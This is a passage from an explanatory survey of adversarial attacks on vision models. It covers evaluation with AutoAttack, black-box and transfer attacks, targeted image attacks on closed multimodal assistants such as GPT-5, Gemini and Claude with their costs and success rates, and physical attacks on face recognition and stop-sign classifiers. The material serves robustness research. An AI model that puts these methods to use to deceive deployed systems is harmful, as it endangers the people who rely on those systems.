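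- Auto-PGD with the usual loss. It begins with a step of 2ε and halves it whenever progress stalls, then resumes from the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. In its basic form this loss takes the correct class's lead over the best rival, divides it by the gap between the first and third scores, and puts a minus sign in front. For 4, 3 and −1 it is −1/5, and it stays −1/5 if all the scores grow a hundredfold.
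- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a boundary, much as DeepFool does, and also tries nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so a vanished gradient does not affect it.

The tests measured the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models at a noise budget of about 8/255. The first model used adversarial training, or training on PGD examples. The other three came from different defence papers.

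| Model | Unaltered images | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Defence A | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Defence B | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Defence C | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Someone who tested defence A with only the first attack would have thought it nearly solved the problem. FAB did not fool defence C on any image. Defence C also shows a warning sign described in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). Attacks with full knowledge of the model should normally beat a black-box attack such as Square, so when Square does better, the gradients are probably unreliable.

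Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, excluding defences that use randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it with 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

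### Where the standard test still overstates robustness

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents AutoAttack as a response to a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who advise testers to use diverse attacks, check that they have converged, and adapt them to the defence. AutoAttack does well on the first two, but it can't adapt to the defence because its settings are the same for every model.

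*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that give every class a "dummy" twin, so that a ten-class model has twenty outputs. The model is trained to classify unaltered images of cats as "cat" and adversarially altered ones as "dummy cat", and the finished system reports both as "cat". An ordinary attack tries to alter the image so that some other output scores higher than "cat". The easiest output to raise is "dummy cat", because the model has been trained to choose it for altered cats. The attack therefore meets its objective, but the system still reports "cat".

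An attack succeeds only if some other class scores higher than both "cat" and "dummy cat", so Yu and colleagues changed the objective to lower both scores together, with more weight on whichever is currently higher. One such defence on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the adapted attack. Within three steps, the adapted attack did better than AutoAttack had in 4,900. For two related defences, the gaps between the two attacks were 10 and 26 points. More computation on the old objective would hardly have helped, because that objective directed the search toward the wrong inputs.

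On more conventional models the error looks small. Liu and colleagues point to a weakness in PGD's objective. Raising the loss lowers the probability of the correct class, but the model misclassifies the image only if a wrong class overtakes the correct one. In their example, one altered image left the correct class at 30% and the best rival at 20%, with a loss of 1.196. Another fooled the model by raising a rival to 57% while the correct class stayed at 35%, even though its loss was only 1.057. PGD missed between 1.5% and 3% of images in this way.

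The SDM attack first lowers the probability of the correct class, then that of the second-ranked class, the third and so on, which leaves more probability for the strongest rival. When it replaced Auto-PGD inside AutoAttack, the attack success rate on eight adversarially trained models rose by only 0.41 percentage points on average, because the other parts of AutoAttack had already found most of what PGD missed.

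The loss during an attack can also be a misleading measure of robustness. Durgule recorded every step of PGD against small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy had similar average loss curves, so a smooth curve that levels off is not evidence of a robust model. The number of steps before the first wrong label distinguished the networks better.

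Long computing times can also lead to errors. On one large ImageNet model, Liu and colleagues needed about 112 hours on a single graphics processor to run AutoAttack and about 3 to run SDM, whose success rate was within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's. To save time, some researchers shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, uses a quarter of the test images, cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and leaves out FAB. The reasons given are sensible, but fewer steps and fewer attacks tend to make a model look more robust, so the results aren't comparable with those of a full run.

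### What full knowledge buys

Carlini and Wagner's tests on Inception v3 indicate what an attacker gains by using a model's gradients thoroughly. The table gives the average L∞ size of the noise, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the success rate in brackets. The iterative method is essentially PGD without the random start.

| Attack | Any wrong class | Random class | Hardest of 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
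| Fast gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none found (0%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

One gradient is enough to make an undefended network give some wrong answer, with a change of about one brightness step per value. The later attacks take more computation, which is worthwhile when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The one-step method almost never produced the chosen answer, while the Carlini and Wagner attack always did, even for the hardest class, with changes of two or three brightness steps.

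Defenders have their model's parameters even if few attackers ever get them, and a test that uses the parameters is more informative. A model that withstands the best attack with full knowledge also withstands anyone who knows less and keeps to the same budget, but the reverse does not hold. For the adversarially trained model in the AutoAttack comparison, Square, which does not use the parameters, gave a robust accuracy of 53% on its own, nine points higher than all four attacks together. A defender who relied on that figure would be counting on the parameters staying secret. Carlini and Wagner considered full knowledge a realistic assumption as well as a cautious one, because an attacker without the parameters can use a surrogate model.

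## Attacking a model one cannot see inside, 2016 onward

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters on their own servers, so an outsider can at most send it images and read its outputs. From 2016 onward, researchers found ways to attack such models using either the model's outputs or the gradients of a different model.

### Training a surrogate

Biggio and colleagues had already attacked a PDF detector through a surrogate trained on 100 samples that the target had labelled. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks whose training images the attacker does not have. The attacker proceeds as follows:

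1. Collect a few images of the right general kind and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a surrogate on these labels.
3. Make new images by shifting each old one in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest.
4. Ask the target to label the new images too, and return to step 2.

Step 3 concentrates the queries near the surrogate's decision boundaries, where the attacker most needs to know whether the two models agree. After a few rounds, the attacker computes noise on the surrogate with an ordinary white-box attack and sends the altered images to the target. Papernot and colleagues tried this on classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The services had trained these classifiers on handwritten digits, so the targets were much simpler than a commercial product.

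A surrogate does not have to imitate the target closely if both models perform the same task. Anyone can download networks trained on ImageNet, and most later work uses these as surrogates instead of training a copy of the target.

### Estimating the gradient from returned scores

An attacker who can read the target's scores can work out the loss for any image, and can therefore measure how the loss changes. To estimate gradient entry i, the attacker moves only that value up and down by a small amount h:

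gᵢ ≈ [loss with value i raised by h − loss with value i lowered by h] / 2h.

If raising an input value by 0.01 gives a loss of 0.3103 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.3097, the gradient entry for that value is 0.0006 / 0.02 = 0.03. Each entry takes two queries, so one full gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image takes 301,056 queries. A ten-step PGD attack would need about three million.

Two well-known methods reduce this number. ZOO, short for "zeroth-order optimisation" (2017), estimates a few randomly chosen entries at a time and changes only those values. NES, or "natural evolution strategies", which Ilyas and colleagues applied to the problem in 2018, moves all the values at once in a random direction and measures the slope along it. The attacker repeats this for many directions and averages them, weighting each by its slope.

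With 50 directions, or 100 queries, the NES estimate is very rough. The cosine of its angle to the true gradient is about √(50 / 150,528) ≈ 0.018, where a perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1. A single random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Each step along the NES estimate therefore makes small but fairly dependable progress, which accumulates over many steps. Ilyas and colleagues also used NES against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service.

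Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, tries random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. Each change fills a randomly placed square and is as strong as the budget allows. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

### When only the label comes back

Most small changes to an image leave its label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot measure a slope. Boundary Attack (Brendel and colleagues, 2017) starts from an image that the target already labels wrongly, such as a photograph of the class the attacker wants. It moves this image toward the original picture in small random steps, rejecting any step that loses the wrong label. The image gradually comes to resemble the original while staying just across the boundary. Brendel and colleagues tried the attack on two models from the company Clarifai, one that recognised brands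 and one that recognised celebrities.

HopSkipJump (2019) extracts more information from each label. It first searches the line between the original image and a misclassified one by repeated halving, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance. It then makes small random changes around that point and asks for a label each time. Averaging the changes, with those that lost the wrong label subtracted, gives the approximate direction that leads directly away from the boundary. The algorithm takes a step in that direction, then repeats the halving search toward the original. Lowd and Meek's search for the boundary of a spam filter worked on the same principle.

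These attacks start from an image that the model already mislabels, and they use queries only to make the noise smaller. A success rate therefore means little without the noise limit and the number of queries.

Sending many queries also risks detection, because a provider can notice a customer who sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. Transfer attacks avoid this risk, which *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists among the drawbacks of methods that query the target.

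### Why noise transfers, and when it fails

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the best overview of transfer in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They reran more than a hundred published attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures and an L∞ budget of 16/255. They computed most of the noise on a single surrogate, ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the image. The targets included other convolutional networks, such as VGG-16 and Inception v3, and vision transformers, such as ViT and Swin, which cut the image into patches and compare them with one another. The table gives the share of altered pictures that each model got wrong.

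| How the noise was computed | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum, four convolutional surrogates | 99.4% | 100% | 99.5% | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| MEF, which looks for flat peaks | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
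| OPS, which averages over transformed copies | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on every other ordinary model. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting. Noise transfers because models trained on the same task have much in common, but each model also has its own quirks. Taking many steps to increase one model's loss increasingly exploits that model's quirks, which does not help against another model.

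The more successful attacks are designed to keep the noise from depending too closely on the surrogate model used to compute it. Momentum adds each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones, so recurring directions build up and those that flip back and forth cancel out. Other attacks average the gradients from resized, shifted or rotated copies of the picture, since noise that survives such changes is less likely to depend on one model's quirks. MEF searches for noise that still causes a high loss when it is changed slightly. Such noise probably still works if the target's loss resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced, whereas noise from a narrow peak in the loss may fail.

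Using several surrogates has a similar purpose, because noise that fools four networks at once depends less on the quirks of each. In the fourth row of the table, VGG-16 and Inception v3 were among the surrogates, so only the results on the two transformers measure transfer. The success rate roughly doubled on both, but was still only 32% on ViT. All four surrogates were convolutional, and Wang and colleagues found that noise made with such ensembles transferred less reliably to transformers.

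The benchmark also shows that some reported progress came from weak comparisons. An attack called VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7% over all 13 models, including five with defences. Several attacks published later did worse, among them AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%. Some attacks that transform the picture had looked good because their designers compared them only with attacks that do not, which are often weaker as a group.

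The benchmark does not compare attacks at equal computing time. It gives most attacks ten steps, but an attack that averages over many copies computes many gradients in each step. The benchmark also counts every wrong answer as a success. One adversarially trained target was wrong on about 40% of pictures under nearly all the weaker attacks, which suggests that it would have got many of them wrong without any attack.

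Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. With 300 steps, an attack called SU always produced the chosen class on ResNet-50, but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT. Everywhere Attack, which Wang and colleagues single out as the best of the targeted attacks that transform pictures, reached 64.2% on VGG-16 and 23.0% on ViT. L2T, though designed for untargeted attacks, did better in the same table, with 80.5% and 41.5%. Against the adversarially trained model, each of the three attacks succeeded on at most 0.2% of pictures.

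Zhang and colleagues investigated a more specific cause of failure, that models rely on different parts of a picture. To compare two models, they selected the fifth of the image patches that mattered most to each, then divided the number selected for both by the number selected for either. The ratio was 0.16 for two vision encoders, SigLIP and CLIP-L, and 0.11 for CLIP-L and LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. Two random selections of a fifth of the patches would also give about 0.11. The overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.22, still low, when they selected patches by their relevance to a written description of the picture. Noise concentrated on the patches that matter most to the surrogate may therefore largely miss those the target uses.

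### Closed multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on transfer concerns multimodal models, meaning chat assistants that accept images as well as text. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, called features, and a language model uses them to write an answer rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. Companies do not publish the encoders of their commercial models, but good open ones exist, especially the CLIP family, which are trained to match pictures with captions.

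The usual targeted attack uses two pictures, a source to alter and a target whose content the model should report. Writing Eᵢ(x) for the features that surrogate encoder i computes from an image x, the attacker looks for the δ that will

maximise the average over i of similarity(Eᵢ(source + δ), Eᵢ(target)), subject to the L∞ norm of δ being at most ε.

M-Attack (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) became the standard baseline. It compares random crops of the altered picture with the target picture, so that the noise carries the target's content at several scales. Its reported success rate was over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

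Zhang and colleagues instead tried to make models give any wrong description. Their grounding-driven attack has GPT-4o write a short caption, uses a CLIP model to find the image patches that match it, and concentrates the noise there. As judged by a model, the attack with three CLIP surrogates succeeded on 80.0% of pictures with GPT-4o, 66.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% with GPT-5.4. The best earlier attack they tried reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7%, respectively.

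The stated budget of 8/255, however, is an average over the picture. Each pixel gets a fifth of that budget, and the rest goes to pixels in proportion to their relevance. A pixel three times as relevant as the average may change by 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 × 8 ≈ 21 steps, so the figures are not comparable with those for an ordinary L∞ budget of 8/255. GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 of 100 chest X-rays altered by the same attack, but the case study gives no error rate for the unaltered X-rays, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes the noise caused.

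*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports the highest targeted success rates, using an attack called VISTA. The attacker first makes 40 copies of the source picture, each with a different small square covered in grey, and asks a multimodal model three questions about each copy. One asks for a plain description, one asks whether the target object is present, and one suggests that it is. With one question about the uncovered picture, this makes 121 queries. The attacker then computes the noise on eight open encoders, putting more of it in the areas where covering the picture changed the answers most.

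The attack has two versions. In the first, an open model, Qwen3-VL, answers the questions. In the second, the commercial target answers them. The table compares both versions with two other attacks from 2026. All four use a budget of 16/255, and only the second version queries the target.

| Attack | Caption similarity needed | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA, no queries to target | 0.3 | GPT-5: 93% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 81% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 64% |
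| VISTA, 121 queries | 0.3 | GPT-5: 97% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 85% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 70% |
| VISTA, 121 queries | 0.5 | GPT-5: 69% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 59% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 31% |
| FRA-Attack | above 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 44.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 50.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 72.9% |
| PRAFAttack with SPARK | 0.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 36.8% | Gemini 4 Argon: 50.7% | Claude Opus 5.5: 72.1% |

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRA-Attack, which filters fine-grained detail out of the surrogates' gradients, on the theory that this detail is mostly specific to the surrogates. For SPARK, presented in *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to produce noise directly from a pair of pictures, then used that noise as the starting point for an existing attack,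 PRAFAttack. Both tests used 1,000 pairs of pictures, while VISTA's used 100.

### What counts as success

In all these tests the target model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and another language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count a score of 0.3 as success. They also asked three people to judge 300 of the answers to the version without queries. The human judges found a match with the target's content in 77.7% of cases, against 79.3% by the automatic score, and the human and automatic judgments agreed on 93.7% of individual answers. At a score of 0.3, then, the model usually describes something like the target.

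The models' descriptions often get the details of the target picture wrong, though. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required a score of 0.8, the success rate of the version with queries fell to 28% on GPT-5, 29% on Gemini and 7% on Claude. The descriptions covered all three of the target picture's keywords in only 22%, 17% and 13% of cases. The attacker can thus often change the general subject of the answer but has much less control over its details. The tests also asked only for a description, so they do not measure how often a model would give a chosen wrong answer to a specific question, or do something harmful as a result.

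The budget matters just as much. When it was halved from 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range, to 8/255, the version of VISTA that queries the target still succeeded on 82% of pictures with GPT-5, but on only 46% with Gemini and 5% with Claude. Shahgir and colleagues found a similar drop on six open models, where halving the budget cut PRAFAttack's average from 61.6% to 22.5%.

The published comparisons also contradict one another. In the VISTA tests, Claude was the hardest of the three models to fool, but in the other two studies the Claude models were the easiest. Differences in model version explain some of the disagreement, but not all. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that M-Attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 9% of pictures, while Yuan and colleagues report 42.1% for the same attack and model, even though their criterion for success was stricter. The results may differ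 because the two groups used different surrogates and pictures.

VISTA's advantage over earlier attacks comes mainly from the lower of those two figures. On GPT-5, M-Attack reached 96% without any queries, which is indistinguishable from VISTA's 97% in a test of 100 pictures. Wang and colleagues found that the apparent gain of a new attack on classifiers depends on how well the attacks it is compared with were run, and this problem has evidently carried over to multimodal models.

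FRA-Attack needs several surrogate models to work well. With one CLIP encoder instead of three, its success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. Extended reasoning hardly protects these models. Yuan and colleagues tested all three with and without it, and FRA-Attack's success rate changed by less than three percentage points on each. They suggest that the noise corrupts the visual features before reasoning begins, so the model reasons from a false account of the image.

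The attacks can also work through the ordinary websites of these services, which resize and compress pictures in unknown ways. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand and report 92% success. That is above the 79% average in their main test without queries, so the pictures they chose may have been unusually effective. Attacks can fail to transfer to other products, as has often happened with cars on the market.

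### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Some researchers doubt that criminals would bother with the attacks in these experiments. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that most studies give the attacker a fixed picture and allow only a tiny change to it. Real attackers can usually choose their input freely and don't mind if it looks odd. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over.

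In a 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers look for the easiest method that works, and that a machine-learning model is only one part of the system they have to get past. One of their case studies is the evasion of the commercial phishing detector described earlier. The ID.me incidents and the spammers' padded messages fit the same pattern, since none of these attacks required a gradient.

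Attackers probably use computed noise more often than incident records show, because an analyst can see a cropped logo but may not notice a faint pattern. This is a reason to treat the records with caution, but it is not evidence that such attacks are common.

The cost of these attacks has fallen. In the VISTA tests, M-Attack took about one minute per picture and used no queries. The stronger version of VISTA used 121 queries, which cost between $0.15 and $0.21. At the same prices, estimating a single full gradient one value at a time would cost roughly $380 to $530. Shahgir and colleagues have published their trained network, so attackers no longer have to understand gradients to use noise that depends on them. The network produces noise in four passes and succeeded on 53.4% of pictures with six open models without further optimisation.

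Some people also need the altered picture to look normal. Shahgir and colleagues present their method partly as protection for owners who want to stop automated systems from scraping their pictures, recognising faces or solving CAPTCHAs. These owners want human visitors to see the original picture, and they don't know which model will process it. Small noise that transfers between models suits both conditions, whereas covering the picture up would hide it from visitors. Someone trying to get a picture past both a human moderator and an automatic one has the same needs.

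Documented attackers have mostly used simpler tricks, and Gilmer and Apruzzese are right that a defence against small noise alone would not have stopped them. But their argument depends on the resources an attack requires and on whether the attacker can use a visible change. It is strongest for road signs and phishing pages, and weakest for pictures that people will also look at.

The table summarises what an attacker can expect at each level of knowledge about the model. The results come from different tests, so they show orders of magnitude rather than a ranking.

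| Knowledge held | Method | Typical cost per image | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and parameters | PGD, Carlini and Wagner | Ten to thousands of gradient steps, no queries | Close to 100% on undefended classifiers |
| Scores | ZOO, NES, Square Attack | Up to 5,000 queries for Square Attack in Croce and Hein's tests | Nine points short of the full set of attacks on an adversarially trained model |
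| Labels only | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | Many queries, each giving one label | A wrong label from the start, with noise that shrinks as queries add up |
| Text answers from a closed multimodal model | VISTA with queries | 121 queries, $0.15 to $0.21, nine minutes | 70% to 97% at a similarity of 0.3, 31% to 69% at 0.5 |
| No access, one surrogate classifier | Ten-step noise, or OPS | No queries | 8% to 37% with basic noise, above 90% with OPS, on undefended classifiers |
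| No access, several surrogate encoders | FRA-Attack, PRAFAttack with SPARK | About 300 gradient steps, no queries | 37% to 77% on closed multimodal models at a similarity of about 0.5 |

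## Noise that must pass through a real camera or laser scanner, 2016 onward

The attacks on image classifiers described so far change the image file. A car or a security camera takes its own pictures, so an attacker usually has to change something in front of the lens or interfere with the sensor. From 2016 onward, researchers tested how much of the noise still reaches the model under these conditions.

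### What printing and photographing do to noise

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed ImageNet pictures altered with adversarial noise on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. They pointed the phone almost straight at the page, in ordinary indoor light. A program used QR codes on each sheet to crop and straighten the photographed pictures. Inception v3, the network they had computed the noise for, then classified them.

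Each row of the table covers 102 randomly chosen pictures. The last column is the "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly after they were printed and photographed.

| Attack | Budget (steps out of 255) | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
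| One gradient-sign step | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Many steps, any wrong class | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many steps, any wrong class | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

The crude one-step noise worked as well when printed as it did on screen at the larger noise budget. The attack that had been strongest on screen lost most of its effect when printed. In the last row it had almost no effect, because the network got only 71.6% of the photographs right even without noise.

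Kurakin and colleagues also tested only pictures that, as digital files, had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence. With one-step noise and a budget of 16, this selection cut accuracy on the photographs to 5.1%. With many-step noise aimed at the least likely class, it raised accuracy to 87.5%. They explain the rise by arguing that many-step attacks reach high confidence through fine adjustments between exact pixel values, which printing destroys. Much the same happens when many-step noise computed on one model fails to transfer to another.

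In simulations, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed few of the adversarial examples, while blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of those made in many steps. Blur weakens the noise by averaging it, as a rough calculation shows. If the noise moves each pixel value up or down by 8 in no regular pattern, and one camera pixel covers 16 printed ones, the camera records an average that typically differs from the original by only 8/√16 = 2. A change of viewpoint weakens the attack further, because the noise no longer lines up with the pixels whose gradients it follows.

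Printers also get colours wrong. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face-recognition network with digital noise that changed each pixel of the face by 1.7 steps on average, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted noise that would still work when the camera moved. An ordinary attack optimises one picture. Their method, *expectation over transformation* (EOT), optimises the average result over many altered views of it. Writing x for the original, x′ for the changed version, t for the chosen wrong class and τ for a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of lighting, the attacker looks for the x′ that will

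maximise the average over τ of [ log P(t | τ(x′)) − λ·d(τ(x′), τ(x)) ].

P is the probability the classifier gives class t. The distance d measures perceived colour difference, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises visible change. No program can average over every possible view, so the algorithm draws a random batch of views at each step and uses the average of their gradients.

Suppose darkening one spot on a toy raises the score for "rifle" by 3 from the front and lowers it by 3 from the side. An attack on the front view alone would darken that spot, but the average effect over the two views is zero. Darkening another spot raises the score by 1 in both views, for an average of 1, so EOT would darken that spot instead.

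The same formula works for solid objects if x is the surface colouring and τ produces a picture of the object in a random pose. For a given pose, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed two such objects and photographed each 100 times while walking around it. Inception v3 had recognised unaltered copies every time.

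| Object | Chosen wrong class | Gave the chosen class | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The attackers had full knowledge of the network, and EOT is not guaranteed to work outside the conditions they simulate. For the turtle and the baseball, they allowed any rotation but varied the camera's distance by only a fifth.

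Noise that must work under more conditions generally has to be larger. In simulations, noise on flat pictures had to withstand moderate rotation, rescaling and changes of light, while noise on solid objects had to work from every side. The average colour difference per pixel was about 100 times greater for the solid objects. Some of the objects were visibly altered, but people could still recognise them.

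### Glasses and patches

An attacker who cannot hide the change can give it an innocent appearance. Sharif and colleagues confined theirs to the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the face picture and cost $0.22 to print. They used a simpler forerunner of EOT, in which a single pattern δ has to work on a whole set of photographs of the wearer. To impersonate person t, they looked for the δ that would

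minimise (sum over the photographs x of loss(x + δ, t)) + κ₁·TV(δ) + κ₂·NPS(δ).

TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns that a camera can record. For each pixel, NPS, or "non-printability score", multiplies the distances from that pixel's colour to 30 colours the printer can produce, so a printable colour scores zero. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two terms.

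Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. Two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, failed to identify them in 80% to 100% of pictures. One wearer needed larger frames, covering 10% of the picture, to fool the 10-person network.

Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. Four of the six pairings succeeded in 88% to 100% of pictures, and the other two in about 16%. A male researcher passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 88% of the time, but only 48% of the time when the system also required a minimum confidence. With that minimum, the two weak pairings never succeeded.

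The glasses worked only for the person they were made for. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) removed this restriction with a round sticker meant to work in any scene. The researchers designed it using EOT, averaging over random backgrounds, positions, rotations and sizes. The network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed sticker beside the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

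Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch exploits the way classifiers are trained. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent one. A patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object, and theirs worked far better than a picture of a real toaster at producing the label "toaster". They expected a patch to have less effect on an object detector, which would probably just report a toaster alongside the other objects.

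Most of the measurements came from patches inserted digitally into 400 random pictures. A printed patch had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. A patch disguised as something else, such as a tie-dye peace sign, kept much of its effect.

### The stop-sign experiments

The best-known physical attack is on road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed black and white stickers that would make a classifier classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Like EOT, their method averages the loss over many conditions, but it includes real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, because simulations may miss physical effects. A mask confines the changes to the sign, since an attacker can't control the background.

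To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the change cover the whole sign and penalised its L1 norm. This penalty favours changing a few places strongly over changing many slightly, so the result showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then computed the final pattern for those places only.

The researchers trained two classifiers, one on 17 common American signs and one on German signs, with the German stop signs replaced by American ones. The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (up to 60 degrees). In the moving tests, a car carrying a phone camera approached the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and the researchers ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures classified as the chosen speed limit.

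| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were by narrow margins. The American classifier assigned 39% confidence to the speed limit and 30% to the stop sign when the sign was viewed from 5 feet away and 15 degrees to the side.

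The researchers also cropped the sign out of every picture by hand, so the classifiers never had to find it. When a program cropped the pictures semi-randomly, the share classified as the chosen speed limit fell to 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one. The American classifier still got 90% of the pictures wrong, and the German one got all of them wrong.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that a car needs a detector, and that the detectors of the day still recognised the stop signs altered by Eykholt and colleagues. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had meant to study classifiers, and that an improved version of their method had since fooled a detector. Whether a car would drive past the sign also depends on its tracker and planner.

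### How visible the change has to be

Eykholt and colleagues argue that physical noise must be strong enough for a camera to record. That minimum is lower than the early experiments suggested. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated Kurakin's test with an iPhone 13 Pro and budgets of 2 to 16 steps. Printing again destroyed ordinary one-step and PGD noise.

The new attack computes the loss from the network's output for the photographed picture. Nobody can calculate an exact gradient through a printer and a camera, so the attack computes the gradient as if printing and photographing left the picture unchanged, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. In many cases the network then misclassified every photographed picture. The same noise worked poorly on the original files because the attack had adapted it to the printer and camera.

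Printing alone therefore doesn't require a visible change. When one is needed, it is largely because the attack must work at many distances and angles, as with a sticker on a road sign.

Other attackers hide the change from people near the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a dotted sticker on the lens, which leaves the object untouched but requires access to the camera. *Invisible Mask* (2018) shines infrared light on the wearer's face, which many cameras record but people can't see. Its search found a light pattern that would fool the face-recognition system in more than 70% of cases. Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so in principle an attacker could fool one by warming or cooling part of an object.

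### Fake and missing objects in lidar

A lidar fires infrared laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. Since each pulse travels to the object and back,

distance = speed of light × delay / 2.

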